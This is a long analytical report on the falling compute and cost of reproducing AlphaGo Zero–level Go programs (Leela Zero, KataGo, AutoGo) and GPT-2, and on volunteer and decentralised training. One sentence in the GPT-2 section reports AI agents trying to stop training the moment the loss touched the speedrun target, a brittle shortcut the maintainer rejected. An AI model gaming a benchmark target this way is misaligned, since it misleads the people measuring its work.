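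The rating graph on the project's website exaggerated how much stronger the program had become. A forum member, Vargo, multiplied the odds from 11 successive test matches in April and May 2018 and calculated that the newest network should beat the one that preceded those matches 93% of the time. When the two played 100 games, it won 78. Luck in the test matches explains part of the gap. A candidate only as strong as the current best has about a 1 in 40 chance of scoring 55% over 400 games, so some of the many candidates tested will pass by luck, and the graph adds their apparent gains to the total. Another reason is that a network can learn to beat its immediate predecessor without improving as much against other opponents.

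Direct matches are a better guide, but volunteers played few games in them. ELF's second network, from the 16-day run, initially beat Leela Zero's best 18–2 in a match with equal time. Leela Zero's later network 213 lost to it by only 18 games to 19. Thirty-seven games are too few to show which program was stronger, and this score would be unsurprising even if either one's true win rate were 60%. In other tests, Leela Zero was generally stronger with equal playouts but weaker with equal time, because ELF's network was half the size and ran faster.

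By December 2019, the volunteers had played 500,000 games without producing a better network. *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020* (Sigaty, 2019) reposted Pascutto's announcement that the first training run was nearly over "after just over 2 years". Pascutto said he did not have the time or energy to set up a second one. He planned to keep the server running until the end of January, but it stayed open until 15 February 2021.

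### Leela Chess Zero and later volunteer projects

Volunteer computing continued after Pascutto's project ended. In January 2018, other programmers used his code to start Leela Chess Zero, which applies AlphaZero's method to chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018) describes almost the same loop. Volunteers play the games and the developers train on batches of them, which contained 32,000 games each in the run then under way. Each new network goes to the volunteers without first having to beat the old one. The first strong series of networks used about 52 million games and levelled off in August 2018. The developers then started again from random play.

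DeepMind had generated 44 million chess games for AlphaZero in a few hours. The volunteers needed months to generate a similar number, but they could keep going. In May 2019, Leela Chess Zero won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, by 53.5 to 46.5. Its developers had given the winning network some additional training with endgame tablebases (databases of perfectly solved positions), so the network was no longer a strict replication of AlphaZero. By June 2025, the project had played more than 2.5 billion games, over fifty times as many as AlphaZero, and was adding about a million a day. Volunteers kept working on Go too, and more than a thousand people have contributed games to KataGo since November 2020.

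### What it cost the organiser and what it cost everyone

Pascutto spent almost nothing on computing compared with the sums in the previous section. He needed a server and enough hardware to train the networks. His largest contribution was unpaid work, which he said "ate a lot of my time especially the first year". Organisers still have some server costs, however. In June 2019, Leela Chess Zero told contributors in *whats going on with training* (2019) that it was moving to temporary cloud servers while its main training server was down. SAI, a descendant of Leela Zero, ran its server on a university's resources.

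The volunteers bore most of the cost, and nobody recorded it. If an average of 300 clients ran throughout the 2.1 years from November 2017 to December 2019, each drawing 250 watts, they would have used 5.5 million GPU-hours and 1.4 million kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost about $207,000. If each card cost $600 and lasted four years, the run would also have used up about $95,000 worth of hardware. The total is roughly $300,000, or between $200,000 and $500,000 for an average of 200 to 500 clients. Cloud companies bore some of this cost, because the README pointed volunteers to instructions for running the client on free trials of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

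The $1.9 million for ELF's run is a rental price, so it isn't directly comparable with the $300,000, and electricity use is a fairer comparison. At 300 watts each, Facebook's 2,000 GPUs would have used about 230,000 kilowatt-hours in 16 days, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers, which is a sixth of the volunteers' estimated consumption. The volunteers went on to train a network twice as large, but much of the difference probably comes from the hardware, since Facebook's V100s have circuits designed for neural networks that the gaming cards of 2017 lacked.

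## KataGo and AutoGo: how the compute needed for a superhuman Go program fell

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo followed DeepMind's compute-intensive method. David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, changed the method to reduce the compute it needed. In May and June 2019, he trained KataGo from random play for 19 days on Nvidia V100s, using at most 28 at a time and about 27 on average, for a total of 513 GPU-days, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo played 4.2 million games, about a fifth as many as ELF, and its final network was the same size as ELF's, with 20 blocks of 256 filters each.

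Wu then played the two programs against each other on a single V100, in three matches of 400 games. KataGo won 239 games when both sides ran 1,600 playouts a move. It won 246 at nine seconds a move, enough time for ELF to run 16,000 playouts, and 254 at 7.5 seconds a move with ELF in a faster configuration. These results put KataGo between 69 and 96 Elo rating points ahead, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. KataGo was therefore only slightly stronger than ELF, but its lead exceeded the margin of error in all three matches.

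### How much less compute KataGo used

ELF's final network took about 74 GPU-years on the same type of chip, 53 times as much as KataGo's. GPU time also depends on how fully each team's software used its chips, so Wu made a second comparison that mostly removes this effect. He counted network evaluations and weighted each one by blocks × filters², the rule already applied to Leela Zero's networks.

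KataGo began with a network of 6 blocks and 96 filters, for which the formula gives 6 × 96² = 55,296. The final network had 20 blocks and 256 filters, which gives 20 × 256² = 1,310,720, so one evaluation of it counts as about 24 evaluations of the first. KataGo switched to 10 blocks after 0.75 days, 15 blocks after 1.75 days, and 20 blocks after 7.5 days. It trained each larger network on the same games as the smaller one and switched once the larger network's predictions were as good.

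For KataGo, Wu could add up the evaluations at each size. For ELF, he multiplied the number of games by their average length and by 1,600 playouts, then subtracted 20% for reused results. By this measure, which he calls crude, KataGo also needed about 50 times less computation than ELF. This agrees with the ratio of GPU-years, which suggests that Facebook and Wu used their V100s with similar efficiency and that faster code explains little of the gap.

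The ratio also implies that KataGo's run took roughly 10²¹ FLOP. ELF's self-play took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for the whole run, or about 5 × 10²² counting only the part up to the final network and applying Wu's 20% allowance, and KataGo's figure is a fiftieth of the latter. On the same basis, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took about 20 times as much compute as KataGo, and its 40-day run more than 200 times as much. Nobody could test whether KataGo had reached AlphaGo Zero's strength, and Jang told Patel that he was not certain which was stronger.

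Wu estimates KataGo's advantage over Leela Zero at a factor of about ten, but this comparison is rougher because some of Leela Zero's training data was no longer online and he had to interpolate. Bugs also slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's run, which exaggerates KataGo's advantage at low levels of play. Other differences favour Leela Zero. Wu's figure for its computation leaves out what was used to generate the ELF games it trained on. Its final networks had 40 blocks, and Wu rated the programs at equal playouts, which gives a larger network more computing time per move. Leela Zero's run also lasted years, so it lost less to delays between machines than KataGo's 19-day run did. Wu therefore considers the factor of ten conservative.

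### Six changes to the method

To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed six of KataGo's changes one at a time. He trained each reduced version for about two days and rated the networks using about 147,000 test games. He then calculated the factor by which the full program had reached the same rating sooner. A factor of 1.5 means the version without the change needed 1.5 times as much training.

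**Playout cap randomization (1.37).** Self-play trains the network to judge who is winning and to choose good moves, which require different amounts of search. Learning to judge who is winning takes many games, because each game yields only one result, and short searches allow more games for the same computation. Learning to choose good moves takes long searches, because a short one rarely departs from what the network already proposed. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a fast one on the rest, and trained only on the full-search turns. The limits were 600 and 100 playouts at first and rose to 1,000 and 200 after two days. At the later limits, four turns take 1,000 + 3 × 200 = 1,600 playouts on average, compared with 4,000 for four full searches. The same computation therefore produces two and a half times as many games, with only three eighths fewer full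 searches. Wu also tried five fixed limits between 100 and 600, and all of them did worse.

**Forced playouts and policy target pruning (1.25).** DeepMind's method mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program sometimes tries a move it would otherwise ignore. If the move looks bad at first, the search drops it, even if a longer look would have shown that it was good. KataGo guarantees each such move a minimum number of playouts:

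minimum playouts = √(2 × P × N)

Here P is the move's probability after the noise and N is the number of playouts so far. After 1,000 playouts, a move with a probability of 1% gets at least four or five, and one with 10% gets at least 14. Most of these moves are bad, and the network learns to copy each move's share of the playouts. KataGo therefore subtracts the extra playouts that the search would not have chosen on its own before it trains the network. This lets the search explore without teaching the network to propose bad moves.

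**Global pooling (1.60).** An ordinary layer of the network moves information across the board by only one point. In two or three of its blocks, KataGo also computes the average and maximum of certain values over the whole board and passes them to every point. This helps because distant parts of a Go board affect each other. In a ko, for example, which is a fight over a single point, the rules forbid an immediate recapture, so a player must first make a threat elsewhere. Global pooling had little effect early in training and more later.

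**Predicting the opponent's reply (1.30).** The network learns to predict the opponent's next move as well as its own. This second prediction has 15% of the weight of the first, and KataGo never uses it when it plays. It adds almost no compute, and the network learns more from each position.

**Ownership and score (1.65).** KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the error was. A map of who ended up with each point does, so training can correct that part of the network's judgement directly. Wu suggests that this should work wherever an outcome is the sum of smaller outcomes that a program can also predict.

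**Go-specific features (1.55).** AlphaGo Zero's input was little more than the stones on the board and the recent moves. KataGo's input also marks how many empty points (liberties) are next to each group of stones, which stones a ladder can capture, and which territory is safe whatever the opponent does. KataGo used a short conventional program to find ladders, which ELF had struggled to learn. The 1.55 factor also includes two shortcuts that end finished games sooner.

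The first four changes would work in other games, and their factors multiply to about 3.6. The last two depend on facts about Go, although the idea behind ownership prediction is more general, and their factors multiply to about 2.6. Keeping DeepMind's original aim of a method that needs no knowledge of the game beyond its rules would mean giving up at least the factor of 1.55.

### From a factor of nine to a factor of fifty

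The six factors multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of five or six between KataGo and ELF unexplained. Wu thinks 9.1 is an underestimate, because several of the changes were still becoming more useful when he stopped the two-day runs. He attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation. To measure these differences, he would have had to repeat ELF's or AlphaZero's run on thousands of chips, which he could not afford.

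Two other differences probably contributed. ELF ran 1,600 playouts on every move, but Wu tested fixed limits only up to 600, so the factor of 9.1 does not include any efficiency ELF lost by searching longer than that. Wu also did not test the effect of growing the network during training. KataGo played 0.4 million games with its 6-block network, 0.6 million with 10 blocks, 1.5 million with 15 and 1.7 million with 20. If it had played all 4.2 million with the 20-block network, at the same number of playouts per game, self-play would have taken about 1.7 times as much compute. The real saving was smaller, because a larger network would have learned more from the early games.

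Multiplying the factors also only approximates the combined gain. Wu removed one change at a time, keeping the other five, and never measured the effect of all six together. Jang told Patel that improvements of this kind often overlap, in which case the combined gain would be smaller than the product.

The 50-fold drop in compute between ELF's run and KataGo's, about a year later, is not a yearly rate of improvement, because some of KataGo's ideas were older than AlphaGo Zero. Facebook's own researchers had built a program in 2016 that predicted later moves, and Go programmers had given their networks liberties and ladders before that. DeepMind left such features out to show that a program could do without them, and ELF left them out because it replicated DeepMind's work. The drop therefore shows how much compute one programmer could save by redesigning a method that its inventors had not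 tried to make efficient. Jang makes a similar point about the first AlphaGo, whose developers had plenty of hardware and wanted above all to get the program working.

Later gains were much smaller. According to KataGo's training history, a run in February 2019 lasted seven days on up to 35 V100s, or at most 245 GPU-days. The June run passed the February run's level after three and a half days and at most 82 GPU-days, a threefold improvement in four months. The next run, which began in December 2019, overtook the June network after 12–14 days on 28 GPUs. The project estimates that this run learned one and a half to two times as efficiently as the June run.

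### The price depends on the level

The June 2019 run passed through every level from random play to slightly better than ELF, so it shows how much compute each level took. Wu gives rough strengths for the best network of each size, and the KataGo project describes the February network as "just barely superhuman". The GPU-days below count every GPU available to Wu up to that point, except in the last row, which uses the average. The last column counts each A100 as 2.5 V100s and applies the $1.71 an hour used earlier for GPT-3.

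| Level | Days of training | V100 GPU-days | Rental cost on A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or top amateur | 0.75 | 15 | About $250 |
| Strong professional | 1.75 | 35 | About $600 |
| Barely superhuman | 3.5 | 82 | About $1,300 |
| Clearly superhuman | 7.5 | 194 | About $3,200 |
| Slightly stronger than ELF | 19 | 513 | About $8,400 |

These prices are for a single successful run, assuming that A100s would be as fully used as Wu's V100s were. The first row is consistent with Wu's remark that several people had already used his code to train from scratch to strong amateur level within days on single GPUs. KataGo was superhuman after 7.5 days. The remaining 11.5 days took more than 60% of the GPU time and raised its rating by about 400 Elo points.

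The compute needed can therefore depend as much on the target strength as on the method. Training a program to beat any human takes about a sixth of the compute needed to beat ELF, and many users of Go programs would not notice the difference in strength. People who report that someone has "replicated AlphaGo Zero" rarely say which of these levels they mean.

### Pushing past ELF

KataGo's next run lasted 157 training days, from December 2019 to June 2020. It used 28 GPUs for the first 14 days, 36 until day 38 and 46 after that. The total was about 6,700 GPU-days, 13 times as much as the June 2019 run. The best network at the end had a rating of 1,919, compared with 908 for the June 2019 network. These ratings were measured at an equal number of playouts, so part of the difference comes from the new network's greater size of 40 blocks. A 20-block network from the same run reached 1,645. The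 best network gained about 230 of its points in the last 12 days, when Wu lowered the learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step).

A 15-block KataGo network kept improving by training on its larger successors' games. It reached a rating of 935, slightly above the 20-block network of June 2019. Leela Zero had benefited from ELF's games in the same way.

After June 2020, KataGo relied on volunteers to generate its training games. By 2022, training its newest networks had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days. The volunteer run was still going in September 2026, by which time 1,520 people had contributed 106 million games, 25 times as many as KataGo played in June 2019. The project depends mostly on a few people with a lot of hardware. According to the KataGo training site, the fifteen largest contributors supplied about 63% of the games. In a typical recent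 week, only 62 people took part, and one of them played well over a third of the games.

In August 2026, KataGo began to switch self-play to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Each transformer layer can combine information from anywhere on the board, so the network does not need special pooling layers to connect distant points. KataGo's developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones, but suspect that training problems still limit them.

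Jang had less success with transformers. He told Patel that he tried hard to make them beat the older type of network in his own Go program and failed. He attributes this to the fact that a transformer has to learn from data that neighbouring points matter most, while the older design assumes it from the start. Jang had far less data than KataGo, so his result is compatible with KataGo's, and an improvement that helps the strongest programs may not help someone with a small budget.

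### AutoGo's 3,000 hours

Jang started AutoGo to find out whether faster chips had made KataGo's improvements unnecessary. By his own comparison, AlphaGo Zero used 464,000 GPU- or TPU-hours, KataGo 12,000 and AutoGo 3,000. He also reports that on 6 April 2026 AutoGo won 80 of 104 games against a current KataGo network, 42 of 55 as Black and 38 of 49 as White. Despite these figures, the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that one person with a quarter of KataGo's 2019 computation built a program stronger than the best public one.

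#### AutoGo learned from KataGo

Jang's comparison marks AlphaGo Zero and KataGo as trained from nothing, but not AutoGo. He told Patel this was because the program he put online had learned by best-response training against KataGo's networks. In such training, the opponent stays fixed and the program gets a reward only for beating it. Jang said he was still checking whether AutoGo could learn from random play. His public code repository, *AutoGo*, includes an example of training by self-play alone, but the folder's name dates it to 26 April, 20 days after the match. The website where anyone can play against AutoGo describes it as "trained from self-play", which omits KataGo's role.

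AutoGo therefore used its 3,000 GPU-hours to catch up with help from an existing program, KataGo. KataGo's 2022 networks took more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days, or over 360,000 GPU-hours, to produce. That is more than a hundred times AutoGo's total and not far below the 464,000 that Jang gives for AlphaGo Zero. Later builders can use KataGo's networks for free, without repeating that computation. It is therefore fair to leave those hours out when estimating the compute needed to match a fixed level, but not when comparing AutoGo with programs that started from nothing.

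#### What the match can show

AutoGo won 80 of the 104 games, which is unlikely to be luck. The 95% range for its true win rate is roughly 69–85%, and the observed rate corresponds to a lead of about 210 Elo points. However, Jang's summary of the match gives the opponent's network but not the number of playouts either side ran. KataGo's training site estimates that doubling a program's speed is worth 150–250 points, so if the two programs were equally strong, running twice as many playouts could account for AutoGo's whole margin. If KataGo played directly from its network with no search, the result would be even weaker evidence of how AutoGo compares with KataGo as people normally use it.

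A second reason for caution is best-response training, in which a program trains to beat one particular opponent. Such a program can learn that opponent's mistakes without becoming equally good against others. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs that beat KataGo this way even though they did not play Go well. AutoGo may be a much better all-round player than those programs, but games against KataGo cannot show that. Matches against opponents it had not trained on would be more informative, as they were for Leela Zero.

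The scoring rules could also have favoured AutoGo. Jang trained it under Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board as alive so that a computer can score the game without judgement. Human players usually agree to remove stones that could not escape capture. Wu trained KataGo under modified Tromp-Taylor rules that do not require a player to capture hopeless stones inside completely safe territory. If the match used the unmodified rules and KataGo left such stones on the board, it would have lost points, and perhaps games, that it would have won under its training rules. Nothing in Jang's account indicates that this happened, but readers need to know the match's rules as well as the playouts to interpret the score.

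Jang dates the match to 6 April, but the KataGo project did not announce the opponent's network, a large model trained with support from a company called ZhiziGo, until 8 April. He may have obtained the network earlier.

Jang's later description of the program is more modest than the match result. He writes in his repository that his best model "plays OK" but has bugs because it misjudges life and death, meaning which groups of stones can avoid capture. He blames the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a program in training doesn't need to recognise a dead group until someone captures it, while the public website removes dead stones before scoring. Life and death is basic to Go, so a program that misjudges it can lose games it was winning against people, whatever its record against KataGo. Jang also calls his compute figure preliminary and says he is rerunning experiments to check it.

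#### Hours on different chips

The 3,000 hours are not directly comparable with KataGo's 12,000 either. Jang used Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards, which are several years newer than KataGo's V100s. If one hour on them is worth 2.5 V100-hours, the ratio for an A100 at peak speed, AutoGo used the equivalent of 7,500 V100-hours and its advantage over KataGo shrinks from a factor of 4 to 1.6. If one hour is worth four V100-hours, the advantage disappears. Better hardware alone could therefore explain why AutoGo needed fewer GPU-hours than KataGo, even before considering that AutoGo learned from a strong opponent.

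The AlphaGo Zero figure in Jang's comparison has the same problem. His 464,000 hours match Huang's estimate for the three-day run, which assumes four TPUs per move. Dividing that figure by KataGo's 12,000 hours gives the fortyfold reduction that Jang mentioned to Patel. With one TPU per move, which is more plausible, AlphaGo Zero would have used about 116,000 hours, and the reduction would be about tenfold. Neither ratio measures the change in computation, because AlphaGo Zero's hours are for first-generation TPUs and KataGo's are for V100s. Counting operations is more reliable and gives a reduction by a factor of about 20.

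#### Are KataGo's methods still necessary?

Jang drew some conclusions about method from his experiments, but he describes them as a "preliminary vibe guess", not peer-reviewed results. He found that network design made little difference at his scale and that the number of playouts did not matter much. Extra training targets such as ownership were unnecessary for a program that learned against KataGo. Starting on a 9 × 9 board saved a lot of time, because the program quickly saw enough finished positions to learn who had won. He also replaced the usual arrangement, in which some machines play while others train, with a simple loop that alternates between playing and training.

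These findings don't contradict Wu's measurements. Several of Wu's changes help a program get more out of weak and noisy data, which is all a program starting from random play has. AutoGo's data came from games against a very strong opponent. Testing whether faster chips alone have made these changes unnecessary would require training from random play on modern hardware, with and without them. Jang's self-play experiments may eventually do this.

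Jang had a $10,000 grant from Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power. Even with KataGo's paper, code and networks to work from, he spent more on exploratory work (about $4,000) than on the final training run (about $3,000). His total spending was 2.3 times the cost of the final run, close to the median ratio of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues found for the compute of large language-model projects.

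Repeating the first 7.5 days of KataGo's 2019 run, by which point it was already superhuman, would also cost about $3,000 on rented A100s. The estimate covers training from random play, and Wu tested the resulting networks in thousands of games against two independent programs. Wu's run and cheaper chips therefore support the claim that a superhuman Go program can now be trained from scratch for a few thousand dollars, even without AutoGo's results.

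## GPT-2: the falling cost of retraining an old language model

Hobbyists can also retrain an old language model cheaply. OpenAI released GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3, in 2019. Training it cost roughly $43,000 at the cloud prices of the time. Today, training a model with the same average score on a set of standard tests costs less than $50. Like AlphaGo Zero, GPT-2 is a fixed target, but its original training took much less compute, something like 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about as much as KataGo's 19-day run and less than 1/300 of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

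### Karpathy's figures

Most of the published prices come from Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla who writes small open programs for training language models. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour for each:

32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

The multiplication is right, but $8 an hour was probably not the price of a single chip. According to Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, it was the price of a Cloud TPU v3 device with a peak of about 420 trillion FLOP per second, and such a device held four chips. If OpenAI used only 32 chips, the run would have cost $10,752. If it used 32 devices, the higher figure of $43,008 is right. That figure matches the $256 an hour reported in Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*,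 though both may come from the same source. Both totals are based on rental prices, and OpenAI may have paid a different amount.

Karpathy first retrained GPT-2 in 2024 with a program called llm.c. His later program, nanochat, covers every stage of building a small chatbot, and its users compete to reach GPT-2's level fastest. Each run below used one machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The machine cost $28 an hour in 2024 and about $24 an hour later.

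| Date | Program | Hours | Rental price | Reduction from $43,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | llm.c | 24 | $672 | 64x |
| October 2025 | nanochat | About 12 | About $290 | 150x |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 | $73 | 590x |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat | 2.02 | $48 | 890x |
| 14 March 2026 | nanochat | 1.65 | $40 | 1,090x |

The October figure comes from Willison (2025), the last one from Apidog, a software company's blog, and the others from Karpathy himself. Karpathy rounds the January reduction to 600x, or 2.5x a year over seven years. The last row would make the rate 2.7x a year. If the starting cost were $10,752 instead, the January reduction would be about 150x, or 2x a year. According to Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the two-hour run costs even less, about $15, on spare cloud capacity, which the provider can reclaim at any time.

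### Cheaper hardware, busier chips and fewer operations

Gundlach splits the first part of this fall, from 2019 to 2024, into three factors. He estimates that the price of an operation fell about tenfold and that Karpathy needed about a third as many operations. He attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 mainly to software that kept the chips busier. But the H100 speed he uses, 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, is Nvidia's figure for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Ordinary 16-bit training can't do this, so the chip's peak speed for such training is half as high. The price of an operation therefore fell only five- or sixfold by 2024, and keeping the chips busier must explain more of the fall in retraining cost than Gundlach thought.

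The same method works for the run of January 2026, using the lower peak speed and *nanochat*'s figure of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| | 2019 | January 2026 | Improvement | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3x | 1.3x |
| FLOP needed | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 22x | 1.6x |
| Utilisation | 11% | 46% | 4.2x | 1.2x |
| Rental price | $43,000 | $73 | 590x | 2.5x |

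The least certain number here is the 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, in ten passes over about 10 billion. OpenAI did not publish the number of passes, and Epoch AI's database, which Gundlach quotes, assumes 20. With 20 passes, the reduction in FLOP would be 45x and the gain in utilisation 2.1x, but the total fall in price would be the same. On either assumption, the reduction in FLOP lowered the price more than cheaper hardware did. With ten passes, the 22x reduction in FLOP is less than half of KataGo's fiftyfold reduction over ELF OpenGo, and it took seven years.

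Part of the fall in cost came from avoiding waste. Karpathy's 2024 run needed fewer than 30 billion tokens, mostly because he used a larger collection of educational web text and didn't have to repeat it. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently in 2019 if it had collected more text of the same kind. He guesses that using the same amount of better text made training two to four times as efficient.

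### The modded-nanogpt speedrun

Many of nanochat's improvements came from modded-nanogpt, a public competition that the researcher Keller Jordan founded. Contestants train a small model on eight H100s and try to reduce its loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, to 3.28 in the shortest time. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Since e^3.28 is about 27, the uncertainty in the predictions of a model at the target is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 27 equally likely tokens.

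The target comes from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. That model has 124 million parameters, a twelfth as many as the one that cost $43,000. Karpathy's code took 45 minutes to train it in May 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants needed three minutes by January 2025. In May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds. At $24 an hour, the price of a run fell from $18 to 54 cents.

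METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster, by the origin of their techniques. Techniques taken directly from published work or software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of known ideas 3.0 and new inventions 1.6. One record cut the time by about 30% by switching to a newly released software library for attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on information from earlier ones.

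Gundlach finds that changes to the architecture contributed most overall, but the speedrun's best-known invention is Muon, an optimiser (the rule for changing the parameters after each batch of text). With an ordinary optimiser, a few directions usually dominate the change to each layer. Muon rescales the change so that all directions count about equally, and the network learns more from each batch.

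Better data could contribute little, because every contestant has to use the same text. Contestants could only handle it more efficiently, for example by loading the next batch in the background. The record that introduced this also included a small change to the attention mechanism, and together the changes saved 2.3%. From January 2025 until recently, progress came in many small steps, none of which saved more than 8%.

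djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes one such step, the record of 81.2 seconds, which three Yale students set. The previous version trained for 1,440 scheduled steps. Stopping 30 steps earlier saved 1.6 seconds but left the average loss at 3.283, just above the target, so the students needed a change that would lower the loss again. They noticed a published idea that starts from a redundancy in attention: part of what a token gets back is information about itself that the network already has. They subtracted this part and let the network learn how much to subtract in each place. The loss after 1,410 steps fell to 3.279. The extra calculation used up two thirds of the time saved, so the gain was about half a second. The change took about 15 lines of code, after dozens of failed experiments.

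The price of a run doesn't include failures like these. METR (2026) estimates that the first 82 records took about 1,650 hours of labour, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates for the rest. At $150 an hour, that is about $250,000 of work to produce a training run that costs 54 cents. Retraining an old model can cost far less than learning how to do it because anyone can now copy the code for free.

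### Can AI agents produce the records?

If AI agents could find these savings by themselves, the labour would become cheaper as well. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce savings that people had already found. In each of 19 tasks, agents started with the code for one record and had to match the next. Agents built on the reasoning models R1 and o3-mini struggled to do so, even with detailed explanations of the exact code changes.

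METR gave newer agents the harder task of finding their own improvements. Six models started from the 78th record, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days with access to 32 H100s. When METR timed their solutions again, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. At that rate, Opus 4.8's gain was worth about $3,750, well below the $10,000 budget. However, the human figure excludes the cost of compute, and METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully.

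The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best agents' ideas were good enough to include but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". Prime Intellect, the company that funded Jang's work on Go, came to a similar view after about 10,000 runs on a related contest for optimisers. Its agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

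Agents have had more success where people had done less tuning. According to RepoPilot, nanochat's last two records came from "autoresearch", Karpathy's system for letting an agent run experiments in a loop. Together, the records cut the time by 18%, from 2.02 hours to 1.65.

### What counts as GPT-2 level

Two Go programs can play each other to show which is stronger, at least under the conditions of the match, but language models have no equivalent contest. Nanochat counts a model as GPT-2 level if it beats GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model can pass while doing worse than GPT-2 on some of the tests, and they cover only part of what people use a language model for. The two-hour run passed narrowly, with a score of 0.2571, less than 0.001 above GPT-2's.

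In March 2026, nanochat switched to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and the time to reach GPT-2's score fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Models may learn more per token from ClimbMix in general, or its text may resemble the tests more closely. Gundlach raises the same doubt about Karpathy's 2024 result, which was measured on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible ending to a short passage. The $672 and $73 runs had to pass different tests, and part of the fall in cost could come from the change of test.

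The speedrun avoids this problem by fixing the text, but a loss target has weaknesses of its own. METR's agents tried to stop training as soon as the loss touched 3.28, and the maintainer rejected this as too brittle. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports cutting the time to reach the target from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The method gives the network hints by retrieving n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. Looking up what usually follows the last few words is a good way to guess the next one, so it lowers the loss, but it may do much less for a model's ability to answer questions. If so, a model could reach the target in 6.7 seconds and still be worse than GPT-2 small at most other things.

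The fall in price is still real, because a small budget now also buys models that score well above GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that one person trained in 43 hours on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. It cost about a fortieth as much as GPT-2 originally did, and its CORE score of 0.384 is about 50% higher. It also cost about 20 times as much as the two-hour nanochat run, so the price depends heavily on the level of performance, as it did in Go.

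### Do the gains hold for larger models?

Muon is the best evidence that a method from a small competition can work at large scale. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open-weight models, adopted it. Gundlach compared the speedrun's methods on models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and found similar gains, slightly larger for the smaller model. But those sizes differ only by a factor of twelve, and frontier models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

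Jordan says that some of the speedrun's tricks are unlikely to scale. Many are settings tuned to one model, one dataset and a run of about 1,500 steps. The run can also be too short for good methods to help. The Yale students found this with an optimiser called AdEMAMix, which keeps an average over tens of thousands of steps. They suspect that such methods could help in longer runs. Karpathy guards against narrow tuning in nanochat by accepting only changes that work for models of every depth, but he has in mind models that cost less than $1,000 to train.

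## Training language models on computers spread across the internet

Retraining GPT-2 takes a couple of hours on one rented machine with eight H100s, but repeating GPT-3's training on the same machine would take about three years. Pascutto faced a similar problem with AlphaGo Zero and asked strangers to lend their computers. Several groups have since tried this with language models, and have trained models with tens of billions of parameters over the public internet. However, most of the computation came from data-centre GPUs, and the largest runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train a frontier model.

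*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two practices that are both called decentralised training. Large companies can spread a single training run across several of their own data centres, while community projects connect computers with many different owners over the internet, as Leela Zero did.

### Why a home connection is too slow

In ordinary pretraining, many machines each hold a copy of the model and process different text. Each machine computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change. The machines average their gradients at every step so that all the copies change in the same way. Because a gradient has one number per parameter, each step requires them to exchange something as large as the model itself.

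For a model with 10 billion parameters, a 32-bit gradient takes 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits. The usual way of averaging moves about twice that volume over each machine's link, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second, the figure in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Links between machines in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes per second, so 400 gigabits is a reasonable value:

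home: 2 × 320 gigabits ÷ 0.06 gigabits per second ≈ 10,700 seconds, or 3 hours

data centre: 2 × 320 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 1.6 seconds

A machine with eight H100s needs roughly 23 seconds to compute one step for a model of this size. In a data centre, the exchange adds little time, and much of it can overlap with the computing. Over a home connection, the exchange would add three hours to each step. Epoch AI calculates that the exchanges alone for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over home connections.

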